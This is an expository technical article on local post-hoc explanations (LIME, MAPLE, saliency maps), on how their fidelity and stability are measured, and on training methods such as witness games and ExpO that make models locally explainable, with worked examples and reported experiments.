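# Training models so that their explanations hold in the neighbourhood of each input

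## Local explanations and how their quality is measured

A local explanation is a simple account, usually one number per feature, of how a machine-learning model's output depends on its input features near one particular input. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have too many parameters for anyone to read off the reasons for a prediction, so the explanation covers only the model's behaviour near that input, where a simple rule may be roughly right. How far the rule holds depends on the model. For many trained models, it fails a short distance from the input or differs considerably between two almost identical inputs. One response is to add a penalty (a regulariser) to the training loss, based on the model's behaviour around each training input, that pushes the model towards behaviour a simple rule can describe.

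Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applications between 0 and 1, and lends at 0.50 or above. An applicant who scores 0.44 asks for an explanation and receives a short list: +0.02 for each extra £1,000 of yearly income, −0.01 for each extra £1,000 of debt, and close to zero for everything else. The applicant can use this list to predict how changes would affect the score. Another £3,000 of income should bring it to 0.50, and so should £2,000 more income together with £2,000 less debt. But if the model's score levels off £1,000 above the applicant's present income, both predictions are wrong, even though the list is correct for the application as it stands.

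### LIME, MAPLE and saliency maps

A post-hoc explainer is a method that explains a model after training, without changing it. The best-known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME needs only the ability to query the model. It first describes the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a document contains or which patches an image contains. It then makes neighbours by switching some of those words or patches off at random, and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each neighbour $z$. Each neighbour gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$:

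$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Finally, LIME fits a linear function $g$, the local surrogate, by minimising the weighted sum of squared differences between $g$ and $f$. To keep the explanation short, it limits $g$ to $K$ features. It selects these with the Lasso (a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero), then refits their weights by ordinary least squares and returns those weights as the explanation.

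People can learn about a model from local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the image patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

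The width $\sigma$ can affect an explanation a good deal. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classified wines. At $\sigma = 0.1$, LIME returned only zeros because almost all the weight was on the original input, which left no spread of points from which to estimate a slope. Raising $\sigma$ from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

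MAPLE avoids a hand-set width by learning its neighbourhoods from data. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, start from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort the training points into groups called leaves. A training point $x_i$ counts as a neighbour of $x$ to the extent that the two share leaves. In a forest of $T$ trees, the weight of $x_i$ comes to

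$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{s_t(x, x_i)}{n_t(x)}$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if tree $t$ puts both points in the same leaf and 0 otherwise, and $n_t(x)$ counts the training points in the leaf that holds $x$. MAPLE keeps the features that do most work in the trees' first splits and runs a weighted linear regression on them. To explain some other model, it trains on that model's predictions in place of the true labels. Where the function is steep the trees cut more finely and the neighbourhood narrows. Next to a sudden jump the neighbours tend to lie all on one side of $x$, which is a useful warning that a straight line may mislead there.

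Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE and LIME on a support vector regression model, measuring how well each explanation predicted the model's output at nearby points. With neighbours close to the input ($\sigma = 0.1$, on features scaled to variance one), MAPLE had the lower error on seven of eight datasets. On the housing data, its root mean squared error was 0.206, against 0.366 for LIME. At $\sigma = 0.25$, however, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features. Which explainer is better therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

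A saliency map involves no sampling at all. It rests on the input gradient, the vector of slopes of the model's output with respect to each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score $S_c$ that a network gives to class $c$ near an image $I_0$ by its first-order Taylor expansion,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

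and display the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels). A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The whole map costs a single backward pass through the network. It is an attribution, meaning a score for each feature's influence, and the line behind it is the tangent at $I_0$, with no width to adjust.

These methods are closely related. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) studies a simplified LIME that draws neighbours $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and weights them equally. It proves that the slope of the fitted line equals the average of the model's gradient over that neighbourhood, and that both equal $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))/\sigma^2$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the fitted line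 becomes the tangent at $x$. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this connection to eight popular explainers, showing that all of them fit a linear function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss they minimise.

### Fidelity and stability

If an explanation is a forecast of the model's behaviour nearby, the obvious test is to check the forecast. Write $N_x$ for the neighbourhood of $x$, as a probability distribution over nearby inputs, and $g$ for the surrogate fitted at $x$. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as

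$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\right]$$

Despite its name, this measure is an error, so lower is better. Some papers instead report $R^2$ over the neighbours, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than the best constant. Point fidelity is the same error measured only at $x$, $(g(x) - f(x))^2$.

Point fidelity is easy to compute, but an uninformative explanation can score perfectly on it. The MAPLE paper gives the example of a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero and whose constant term equals $f(x)$. For the loan applicant, this surrogate would predict a score of 0.44 whatever the applicant changed, so it would give no information about why the applicant fell short.

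Explanation stability compares explanations with one another. If $e(x, f)$ is the vector of coefficients or attributions at $x$, then

$$S(f, e, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[\lVert e(x, f) - e(x', f)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

and again lower is better. Two applicants with nearly the same file should get nearly the same list. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a worst-case version: they search a small ball around $x$ for the neighbour that maximises the change in the explanation divided by the distance moved. For one photograph of a bull mastiff they found a neighbour that looks the same to the eye and to which the network gave almost the same probability for the same class (0.7307, against 0.7308 for the original). The two saliency maps were strikingly different.

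Coefficient stability and neighbourhood fidelity cannot substitute for each other. The constant surrogate has zero coefficients everywhere, so its coefficients are perfectly stable, but its neighbourhood fidelity can be arbitrarily bad. Even when the input is fixed, changing only the sampling can produce quite different coefficients that fit about equally well. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest trained on census data and shuffled columns of the sampled neighbours in several ways. The top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the mean squared error on held-out points stayed between 0.00641 and 0.00658.

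An average error over a neighbourhood can also hide a larger error near its centre. In another of Burger's experiments, on a two-dimensional classification problem, surrogates had a mean squared error of 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the point they were meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the sampled neighbours fell that close. All of these numbers measure agreement with the model, so a surrogate can score well even if the model is bad.

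### A parabola worked by hand

Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, with one feature, and draw neighbours $x' = x + \varepsilon$ where $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Expanding the square gives

$$f(x') = x^2 + 2x\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

The slope of the best line is $\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon, f(x'))/\sigma^2$. The term $2x\varepsilon$ contributes $2x$, and $\varepsilon^2$ contributes nothing because it is symmetric about zero and so has no linear trend. The best intercept includes the mean of $\varepsilon^2$, which is $\sigma^2$, so the residual is $\varepsilon^2 - \sigma^2$. For normal $\varepsilon$, the mean square of the residual is $3\sigma^4 - \sigma^4 = 2\sigma^4$, which is the neighbourhood fidelity and is the same at every $x$.

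Stability measures how much the explanation changes between the input, where its slope is $2x$, and the neighbour, where its slope is $2x'$. Without the intercept, the mean squared difference is $\mathbb{E}[(2\varepsilon)^2] = 4\sigma^2$.

| Quantity | Formula | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood fidelity, best line | 2σ⁴ | 0.125 | 0.0002 |
| Neighbourhood fidelity, tangent | 3σ⁴ | 0.1875 | 0.0003 |
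| Point fidelity, best line | σ⁴ | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| Point fidelity, tangent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability of the slope, either line | 4σ² | 1 | 0.04 |

The tangent has better point fidelity but worse neighbourhood fidelity, because it matches the curve exactly at $x$ and moves away from it further out. Making $\sigma$ five times smaller cuts the fidelity error by a factor of 625 and the instability by a factor of 25, with no change to the model, so a fidelity figure means very little without its $\sigma$. The worst-case ratio does not shrink with the neighbourhood, because the slope changes by exactly 2 per unit of distance, however small the ball.

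If the model is $cx^2$ instead of $x^2$, the two scores become $2c^2\sigma^4$ and $4c^2\sigma^2$, so halving the curvature divides both by four. For a smooth curve like this one, reducing the curvature improves both fidelity and stability.

A fitted line can be stable but inaccurate when the model has fine ripples. Take $f(x) = 0.1\sin(20x)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. The neighbourhood covers many full waves, so the average gradient is practically zero and the fitted line is flat at every input. This makes it almost perfectly stable. But its mean squared error is about 0.005, which equals the variance of the function, so the line explains none of the model's behaviour. The tangent's slope, meanwhile, swings between −2 and 2 within a sixth of a unit.

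### Why change the model at all

No straight line can do better than $2\sigma^4$ on the parabola. A better explainer can reach that minimum more reliably or with fewer samples, or can use something more complex than a line, so improving the explainer is a serious alternative to changing how the model is trained. But as long as the explanation has to be a short list of coefficients, part of the error comes from the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this for LIME, noting that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Stability also depends on the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see its erratic behaviour. A loan applicant wants advice that still works after a small change in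 circumstances, and an explanation can honestly offer that only if the model behaves steadily.

Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem: however accurate a surrogate is over one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of its class could achieve over the whole input space. The bound is zero only when the model itself belongs to that class. Making a network nearly linear around each data point does not make it a linear model, but it does widen the region over which a single linear surrogate is accurate.

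*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) takes the point of view of the applicant, who knows the prediction at one point and perhaps something general about the kind of function the bank uses. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on a random sample of other points that the prediction alone does not. If the applicant knows only that the function is differentiable, a gradient is uninformative, because the function could follow its tangent for a tiny distance and then take any values. If the function comes from a class with low gradients and low curvature, the gradient is informative. This is probably the best theoretical argument for training models to be smooth, but the theorem needs a bound that holds across the class, whereas a training penalty only lowers an average around the training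 points.

### The training objective, and what it leaves open

The methods that act on the model during training mostly share one form. For $N$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, they choose the model that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f, N_{x_i})\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, such as squared error, $\mathcal{R}$ is the neighbourhood penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's weight. At $\gamma = 0$ this is normal training. If $\mathcal{R}$ is neighbourhood fidelity with a linear surrogate, a very large $\gamma$ forces the model towards a straight line around every training point, even if this reduces accuracy. The neighbours need no labels, because the penalty compares the model with a simplified version of itself. Running a full explainer such as LIME at every training step is slow and may not be differentiable,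 so each method needs a substitute for $\mathcal{R}$ that is faster to compute. ExpO, the method of Plumb, Perer and colleagues, uses the error of a quickly fitted line.

All such penalties target explanation quality by rewarding a model for being easy to describe, regardless of what the description contains. For example, a lending model that subtracted a fixed amount for living in a certain postcode would have perfect fidelity and stability for that feature.

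Penalties on content work differently, and the standard example is the method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. An expert marks the features that should not matter, in a table $A$ where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$. The training loss then includes the term

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

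where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\lambda_1$ is the penalty's weight. It shrinks the input gradient on the marked features and leaves the others alone.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a decoy. They placed a small grey square in a random corner of each training image, and its shade indicated the digit. In the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in testing, compared with 96% for the same network trained on clean digits. Marking the squares in $A$ returned test accuracy to the clean level. A fidelity or stability penalty would not necessarily have prevented the failure, since a rule that reads the digit from the square's shade can be smooth. The content penalty could prevent it because someone knew about the squares and marked them.

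The two kinds of penalty are not completely distinct. If the expert marks every feature of every example, $A$ contains no knowledge about particular features, and the penalty makes all the input gradients small. This flattens the model everywhere, which is a stronger requirement than local linearity. A steep straight line has perfect fidelity and stability, but this penalty would still penalize it.

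## Training a predictor alongside simple local witnesses

A training algorithm cannot usefully differentiate through the fitting of a decision tree, because small changes to the network's outputs either leave the tree's splits unchanged or change them abruptly. It can instead fit the tree, hold it fixed, and then adjust the network slightly so that its outputs move closer to the tree's. *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), a workshop paper, took this approach with linear surrogates for time series. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) extended it to decision trees and molecules and added most of the theory.

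Both papers train a flexible network, the predictor $f$, together with a collection of local surrogates, which the 2019 paper calls witnesses. Each witness belongs to one neighbourhood and comes from a simple family $\mathcal{G}$, such as linear functions or shallow trees. Because every neighbourhood has its own witness, the predictor can approximate different functions from $\mathcal{G}$ in different neighbourhoods. With linear witnesses, the predictor can match them only approximately, since a predictor that was exactly linear in every neighbourhood would be linear everywhere.

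The neighbourhood $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ is a finite set of real data points. In a time series it is a window of $\varepsilon$ steps on either side of the current one, and for a molecule it is the set of structurally similar molecules in the dataset. The gap between the predictor and the best witness is

$$\Delta_i(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \mathrm{dev}\big(g(z), f(z)\big)$$

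where $m_i$ is the number of points in the neighbourhood and dev is any measure of disagreement that is zero only when the two outputs are equal. If dev is the squared difference, $\Delta_i$ is the neighbourhood fidelity of the best surrogate in the family.

### Three ways to penalise the gap

The uniform criterion puts a hard limit $\delta$ on the gap in every training neighbourhood:

$$\min_f \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_i(f) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } i$$

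This gives the strongest guarantee but is also the most restrictive, because the predictor has to stay within the limit even where the data clearly do not follow a line or a small tree.

The symmetric game replaces the limit with a penalty of weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_f \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\Delta_i(f)\Big]$$

This is the general training objective from the end of the previous section, with the weight renamed. Lee and colleagues describe it as a co-operative game because the predictor and the witnesses both do better when they agree. The game is symmetric because the same gap, over the same points, counts for both. A few neighbourhoods can keep a large gap if closing it would reduce accuracy too much.

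In the asymmetric game, each witness $\hat{g}_{x_i}$ still fits the predictor's outputs across the whole neighbourhood, but the predictor's penalty includes only the gap at the centre:

$$\min_f \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dev}\big(f(x_i), \hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The witness depends on all the predictor's outputs in the neighbourhood, while the predictor receives only one number per point, the witness's value at $x_i$. Although the penalty covers only the error at $x_i$, the witness cannot evade it by matching the predictor only there, as a constant surrogate could, because it has to fit all the neighbours.

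The asymmetric game requires less computation. With $\varepsilon = 9$, a point in the middle of a time series belongs to 19 windows, so 19 witnesses influence the predictor's output there in the symmetric game, possibly in different directions, compared with one in the asymmetric game. Windows at the ends of a sequence also hold fewer points, which makes the symmetric sum harder to compute in parallel. In the 2019 experiments, the asymmetric game processed 20.6 sequences per second and the symmetric game 14.6. For squared error, a sum of squared distances to several witness values has the same gradient as one suitably scaled squared distance to their weighted average. Computing that average first brought the symmetric game up to 20.4 sequences per second, but this method does not carry over to other measures of disagreement.

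Training alternates between the two players:

1. Run the predictor on the training points and their neighbours, and record its outputs.
2. Fit a witness to those outputs in each neighbourhood. Linear witnesses have a closed-form solution, and trees use a standard greedy algorithm.
3. Hold the witnesses fixed and take a gradient step on the predictor.
4. Refit the witnesses to the new outputs and continue.

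Training does not differentiate through step 2, so the witnesses can be trees. For linear witnesses in the symmetric game, holding them fixed still gives the correct gradient for the predictor, because a tiny change to the best-fitting line does not change its error to first order. In the asymmetric game, the predictor and witnesses minimise different quantities, so training does not reduce a single loss, and it is not obvious where it will settle.

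### How many neighbours a witness needs

The penalty has no effect if the witnesses can fit any set of outputs. Take the parabola $f(x) = x^2$ again, with a straight-line witness and the two neighbours $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The line $g(x) = x$ passes through both points, so the gap is zero and the penalty does not push the predictor towards a straight line. With a third neighbour at $x = 2$, where $f$ is 4, the best line becomes $g(x) = 2x - \tfrac{1}{3}$. It misses the three points by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the mean squared gap is 2/9.

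Lee and colleagues call a neighbourhood size $m$ effective for a family $\mathcal{G}$ if, for every function outside the family, there is a set of $m$ points on which no member of $\mathcal{G}$ matches that function exactly. For linear witnesses on $d$ inputs, the smallest effective size is $d + 1$. The constant term counts as an input, so the parabola has $d = 2$ and needs three points. For decision trees of depth $k$, the smallest effective size is $2^k + 1$. A tree of depth 2 has four leaves, so it can put each of four molecules in its own leaf and copy the predictor's output for each, but with five molecules at least two must share a leaf.

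The definition guarantees only that there is some set of $m$ points on which no witness matches the predictor exactly, and the neighbourhoods in the training data may not include that set. For example, three neighbours on a straight stretch of a curved function produce no penalty. A neighbourhood of fewer than $m$ points can still produce a penalty if the witness is restricted, for example by a greedy tree algorithm that fails to find the tree that fits perfectly.

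### What the predictor settles on

For linear witnesses, Lee and colleagues worked out the equilibrium of each game, the point at which neither player can improve. The theorem assumes squared error throughout, neighbourhoods of equal size, and a predictor that can take any value at each training point. In the asymmetric game the result is

$$f(x_i) = \frac{y_i + \lambda\,\hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)}{1 + \lambda}$$

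so the prediction is a weighted average of the true label and the witness's value. At $\lambda = 1$ they count equally, and at $\lambda = 9$ the witness counts for nine tenths. The symmetric game has the same form, but with the average of all the witnesses whose neighbourhoods contain $x_i$.

The formula is circular, since the witness is itself a fit to $f$. The effect is easier to see with constant witnesses, where the best witness is the mean of the predictor's outputs in the neighbourhood. Each output is then a mixture of its own label and its neighbours' outputs, which are themselves mixtures of the same kind. Expanding this recursion gives a weighted sum of the label, the local average of the labels, the average of those averages, and so on, where each weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the previous one. The symmetric game averages twice per round because it takes the mean of several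 witnesses that are already means.

For example, suppose that a long series has the label 0 everywhere except for a single 1, that each neighbourhood is a point and its two immediate neighbours, and that $\lambda = 1$. Solving the equations gives these outputs:

| Distance from the odd point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor, asymmetric game | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
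| Predictor, symmetric game | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Both games shrink the spike and spread it over its neighbours, and the symmetric game spreads it further. With linear witnesses, labels that already lie on a line stay unchanged, while isolated bumps shrink. Shrinking them should improve accuracy if they are noise and reduce it if they are real.

Under the uniform criterion, by contrast, the predictor matches the label exactly wherever the limit $\delta$ allows, and elsewhere it takes the permitted value nearest the label.

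The equilibrium is not unique when a neighbourhood has too few points to determine a line, because many lines then fit equally well. Lee and colleagues therefore fit their linear witnesses by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so always has a single solution. The theorem also assumes that the output at each training point can be chosen independently. But a real network shares its parameters across all inputs, so its behaviour on new data has to be tested experimentally.

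### Bearings and share prices

The main time-series test used NASA recordings of vibration in four mechanical bearings, cut into 200,736 sequences. A recurrent network predicted the next 20 points from the first 80 points of each sequence. The witnesses were linear autoregressions, which predict the next reading from the last two readings of all four channels. They have nine inputs including the constant, so a neighbourhood needs at least ten points, which a radius of $\varepsilon = 9$ provides. The baselines were the same network trained without a penalty and a single autoregression for all the data.

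The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for the asymmetric game on held-out sequences, in units of 0.01. The gap is the root mean squared difference between the predictor and the witness at the centre of each window. The last column measures how much the witness's coefficients change from one time step to the next.

| Penalty weight λ | Forecast error | Gap to witness | Change in coefficients |
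|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 8.136 | 4.197 | 7.341 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 | 7.197 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 | 5.706 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 | 1.177 |
| 100 | 9.794 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| Single autoregression | 9.832 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the network forecasts slightly better than with no penalty, but the gap barely changes. At $\lambda = 1$ the gap falls by 18% and the error rises by 2%. At $\lambda = 10$ the gap falls by 73%, but the network loses about two thirds of its advantage over the single autoregression. On this dataset, then, a large improvement in the explanations requires a large loss of accuracy. The symmetric game gives nearly the same figures at every weight, with a marginally smaller gap, so there is little reason to use it here.

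According to the supplement to *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, a larger radius $\varepsilon$ makes the coefficients steadier because consecutive windows share more of their points. But it also raises the forecast error and widens the gap between the predictor and the witness at the window's centre, because the centre point has less influence on the fit.

In their 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues also used daily share prices from the S&P 500, forecasting seven days from the previous 30. They report a gap of 0.427 with the asymmetric game and 0.571 without it, in the same units. The forecast error hardly changed (1.478 with the game and 1.472 without it), and a single autoregression had an error of 1.557.

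This trade-off looks better than the one for the bearings, but the neighbourhoods were much too small by the standard the group published a year later. Each witness had 29 inputs (four prices for each of seven days, plus a constant), so it needed at least 30 points under that standard. A radius of six days gives at most 13. With so few points, ordinary regression could have fitted the predictor's outputs perfectly whatever they were, so the gap exists only because ridge regression shrank the coefficients. This makes it hard to know how much of the 25% reduction came from the predictor becoming more nearly linear.

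### Molecules

For molecules, the predictor and its witnesses use different inputs. The predictor is a graph convolutional network, which passes information between atoms along their chemical bonds. The witnesses are decision trees whose input is a Morgan fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no entries for whether the molecule contains particular substructures. A chemist can follow a tree that splits on whether a molecule contains a certain ring, even though the network isn't given that feature as an input.

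The toxicity experiment used Tox21, a dataset of 7,831 molecules with 12 yes-or-no toxicity labels, most of them "no". Two molecules counted as neighbours if their Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure of structural overlap, exceeded 0.6. About 60% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of more than two, and the median size of those neighbourhoods was 59. The tree depth $k$ varied with neighbourhood size so that each of these neighbourhoods contained at least $2^k + 1$ molecules. The other 40% could not meet this minimum because even a single split can separate two molecules, so the penalty probably had little direct effect on them.

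Lee and colleagues scored everything by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They compared witnesses with the predictor using a version of AUC that counts how often both put a pair of molecules in the same order.

| AUC on test molecules (higher is better) | No penalty | Symmetric game | Uniform constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
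| Predictor against true labels | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Witnesses against true labels | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Witness against predictor, within each neighbourhood | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Witnesses against predictor, each at its own molecule | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The symmetric game improved both agreement scores without reducing accuracy. The uniform constraint lowered AUC by 0.071, and its agreement within neighbourhoods was only 0.005 higher than the symmetric game's. On the training data, the symmetric game had left large gaps in a tiny fraction of neighbourhoods, and forcing the network to reduce them seems to have caused the drop in AUC. An ordinary decision tree trained on the labels reached an AUC of only 0.617, so the network's added complexity did improve its predictions.

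The gain is larger at each witness's own molecule (0.045) than within neighbourhoods (0.024), but the neighbourhood score matters more to a chemist who wants to know what a modification would do. The absolute level of the neighbourhood score is hard to interpret because a tree gives every molecule in a leaf the same output, and the formula counts these ties as failures.

Shallower trees are easier to read, so Lee and colleagues also cut the permitted depth by up to three levels. For the penalised network, agreement at each witness's own molecule fell only from 0.967 to 0.958, still well above the 0.922 that the ordinary network reached with full-depth trees. They then drew both networks' trees for one molecule, growing the ordinary network's tree until its local agreement matched that of the penalised network's tree. The ordinary network's tree was deeper and very lopsided, with each split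 separating a single molecule from the rest, so it was closer to a list of exceptions than to a rule.

In the last experiment, which used no labels, Lee and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on 1.5 million molecules from the ZINC database and tested it on 20,000 others. The model compresses each molecule into a probability distribution over a short vector and then reconstructs the molecule from it. Trees served as witnesses for the compression step. The penalty reduced the mismatch between encoder and trees from 4.64 to 3.98. The evidence lower bound, a score for the whole model where higher is better, was −21.5 with the penalty and −21.6 without. When the trees' outputs replaced the encoder's, it dropped to −25.1 with the penalty and −25.4 without. The penalty therefore made the trees slightly better stand-ins for the encoder, but using them still lowered the score by 3.6, compared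 with 3.8 without the penalty.

All of these comparisons are with the same network trained without a penalty. None is with another way of making a network smoother, such as a penalty on the input gradient, so they don't show whether the witnesses themselves are needed. The studies also didn't ask people to use the explanations. Lee and colleagues cautioned that a model which follows a known kind of function locally is not necessarily interpretable to a person.

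### What later work kept and dropped

The experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used networks that are small by present standards. Later work still trains networks so that a simple model can describe them, but mostly without a separate witness for each input.

ExpO, from Plumb and colleagues, is the closest method to this one. It also penalises the error of a local linear fit, but it draws neighbours at random and differentiates through the fit, so it needs neither chemical similarity nor alternating updates. Decision trees can't serve as its local models because the fit must be differentiable. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019), from the same MIT group as the witness method, does without surrogates. It trains piecewise linear networks to enlarge the region around each point where the gradient is provably stable.

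For time series, the 2018 paper includes a variant in which the network outputs autoregression coefficients and the witnesses keep them consistent. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) uses a similar design without witnesses. Its model outputs a matrix of coefficients at each time step, and the loss penalises the squared change from one step to the next. If that change is zero, the model is an ordinary linear autoregression on the training data.

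Another objection is that local witnesses, however many there are, do not explain the model as a whole. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, object to learning a separate interpreter for each sample. They still train an unrestricted predictor jointly with an interpreter, but use one interpreter for all inputs. It takes the outputs of the predictor's hidden layers as input and linearly combines a small number of learned concepts.

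Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, make the related point that someone with an explanation for one patient cannot tell whether it applies to the next. They fit one tree to each of a few regions that an expert defines in advance, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalise the length of the trees' decision paths. Since path length has no gradient either, they train a second small network to estimate it from the predictor's parameters. This handles non-differentiable trees without alternating updates, but the estimator is delicate and needs frequent retraining.

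Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, return to alternating updates, but with one linear surrogate for the entire dataset. At each step, their algorithm sets the weight between accuracy and agreement so that both improve where possible. On the MAGIC dataset, the mean squared gap between network and surrogate fell from 0.11 to 0.00003, but the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, also fell, from 0.86 to 0.82. LIME's explanations became more faithful, with their neighbourhood error falling from 0.12 to 0.006. However, a network that close to a single linear function is nearly linear across all the data, and local witnesses were meant to avoid that restriction.

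## Penalising the error of a fitted local line

The witness method needs a ready-made set of neighbours for every input, such as the nearby steps of a time series or the similar molecules in a dataset. Tabular data (houses, patients, loan applications) rarely come with one. ExpO-Fidelity (Plumb et al., NeurIPS 2020) creates neighbours by adding random noise to an input's features. It fits a straight line to the model's outputs at those points and adds the line's mean squared error to the training loss.

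### One training step

For each training input $x$, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw $m$ neighbours $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ from a normal distribution centred on $x$.
2. Run the model on each neighbour and record its prediction $\hat{y}_j$.
3. Fit a linear function to these predictions by ordinary least squares, which gives the coefficients $\beta$.
4. Compute the penalty, which is the mean squared residual of the fit:

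$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{y}_j - \beta^\top x'_j\right)^2$$

5. Multiply $\mathcal{R}$ by the weight $\gamma$, add it to the prediction loss, and take a gradient step on the model's parameters.

Each $x'_j$ needs an extra entry equal to 1, because otherwise the line would have to pass through the origin.

Step 5 looks awkward, because the coefficients $\beta$ depend on the predictions and therefore on the parameters too. Least squares has an explicit formula, so software can differentiate through it automatically. The result is also very simple. As with linear witnesses, a tiny movement of the best line has no first-order effect on its error, so the derivative with respect to each prediction is just its residual, rescaled:

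$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \hat{y}_j} = \frac{2}{m}\left(\hat{y}_j - \beta^\top x'_j\right)$$

For the earlier parabola $f(x) = x^2$, with neighbours at 0, 1 and 2, the model outputs 0, 1 and 4. The best line, $2x - \tfrac{1}{3}$, leaves residuals of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so a gradient step pushes the two outer outputs down and the middle one up twice as hard. A real network can't move the three outputs independently, so the actual change only roughly follows these pushes. The residuals of a least-squares line always add up to zero and have no linear trend. The penalty therefore acts only on the bend, not on the average output or the slope, and the prediction loss can still make the model as steep as needed to fit the data.

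### The cost, and a cheaper version

With $d$ features and $m$ neighbours, fitting the line takes on the order of $d^3 + d^2m$ operations for each training input. The $d^2m$ term comes from building a table of products between features, and the $d^3$ term comes from solving the resulting equations. Each neighbour also requires another run of the network. As with linear witnesses, the penalty has no effect unless there are more neighbours than coefficients, so a dataset with 90 features needs at least 92 neighbours per training input.

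Plumb and colleagues therefore also tested ExpO-1D-Fidelity, which picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalises the error of a line fitted along it. This reduces the computation to the order of $m$, regardless of the number of features, and three neighbours are enough for a penalty above zero. On a dataset with 90 features, each iteration ran about twice as fast as with the full version.

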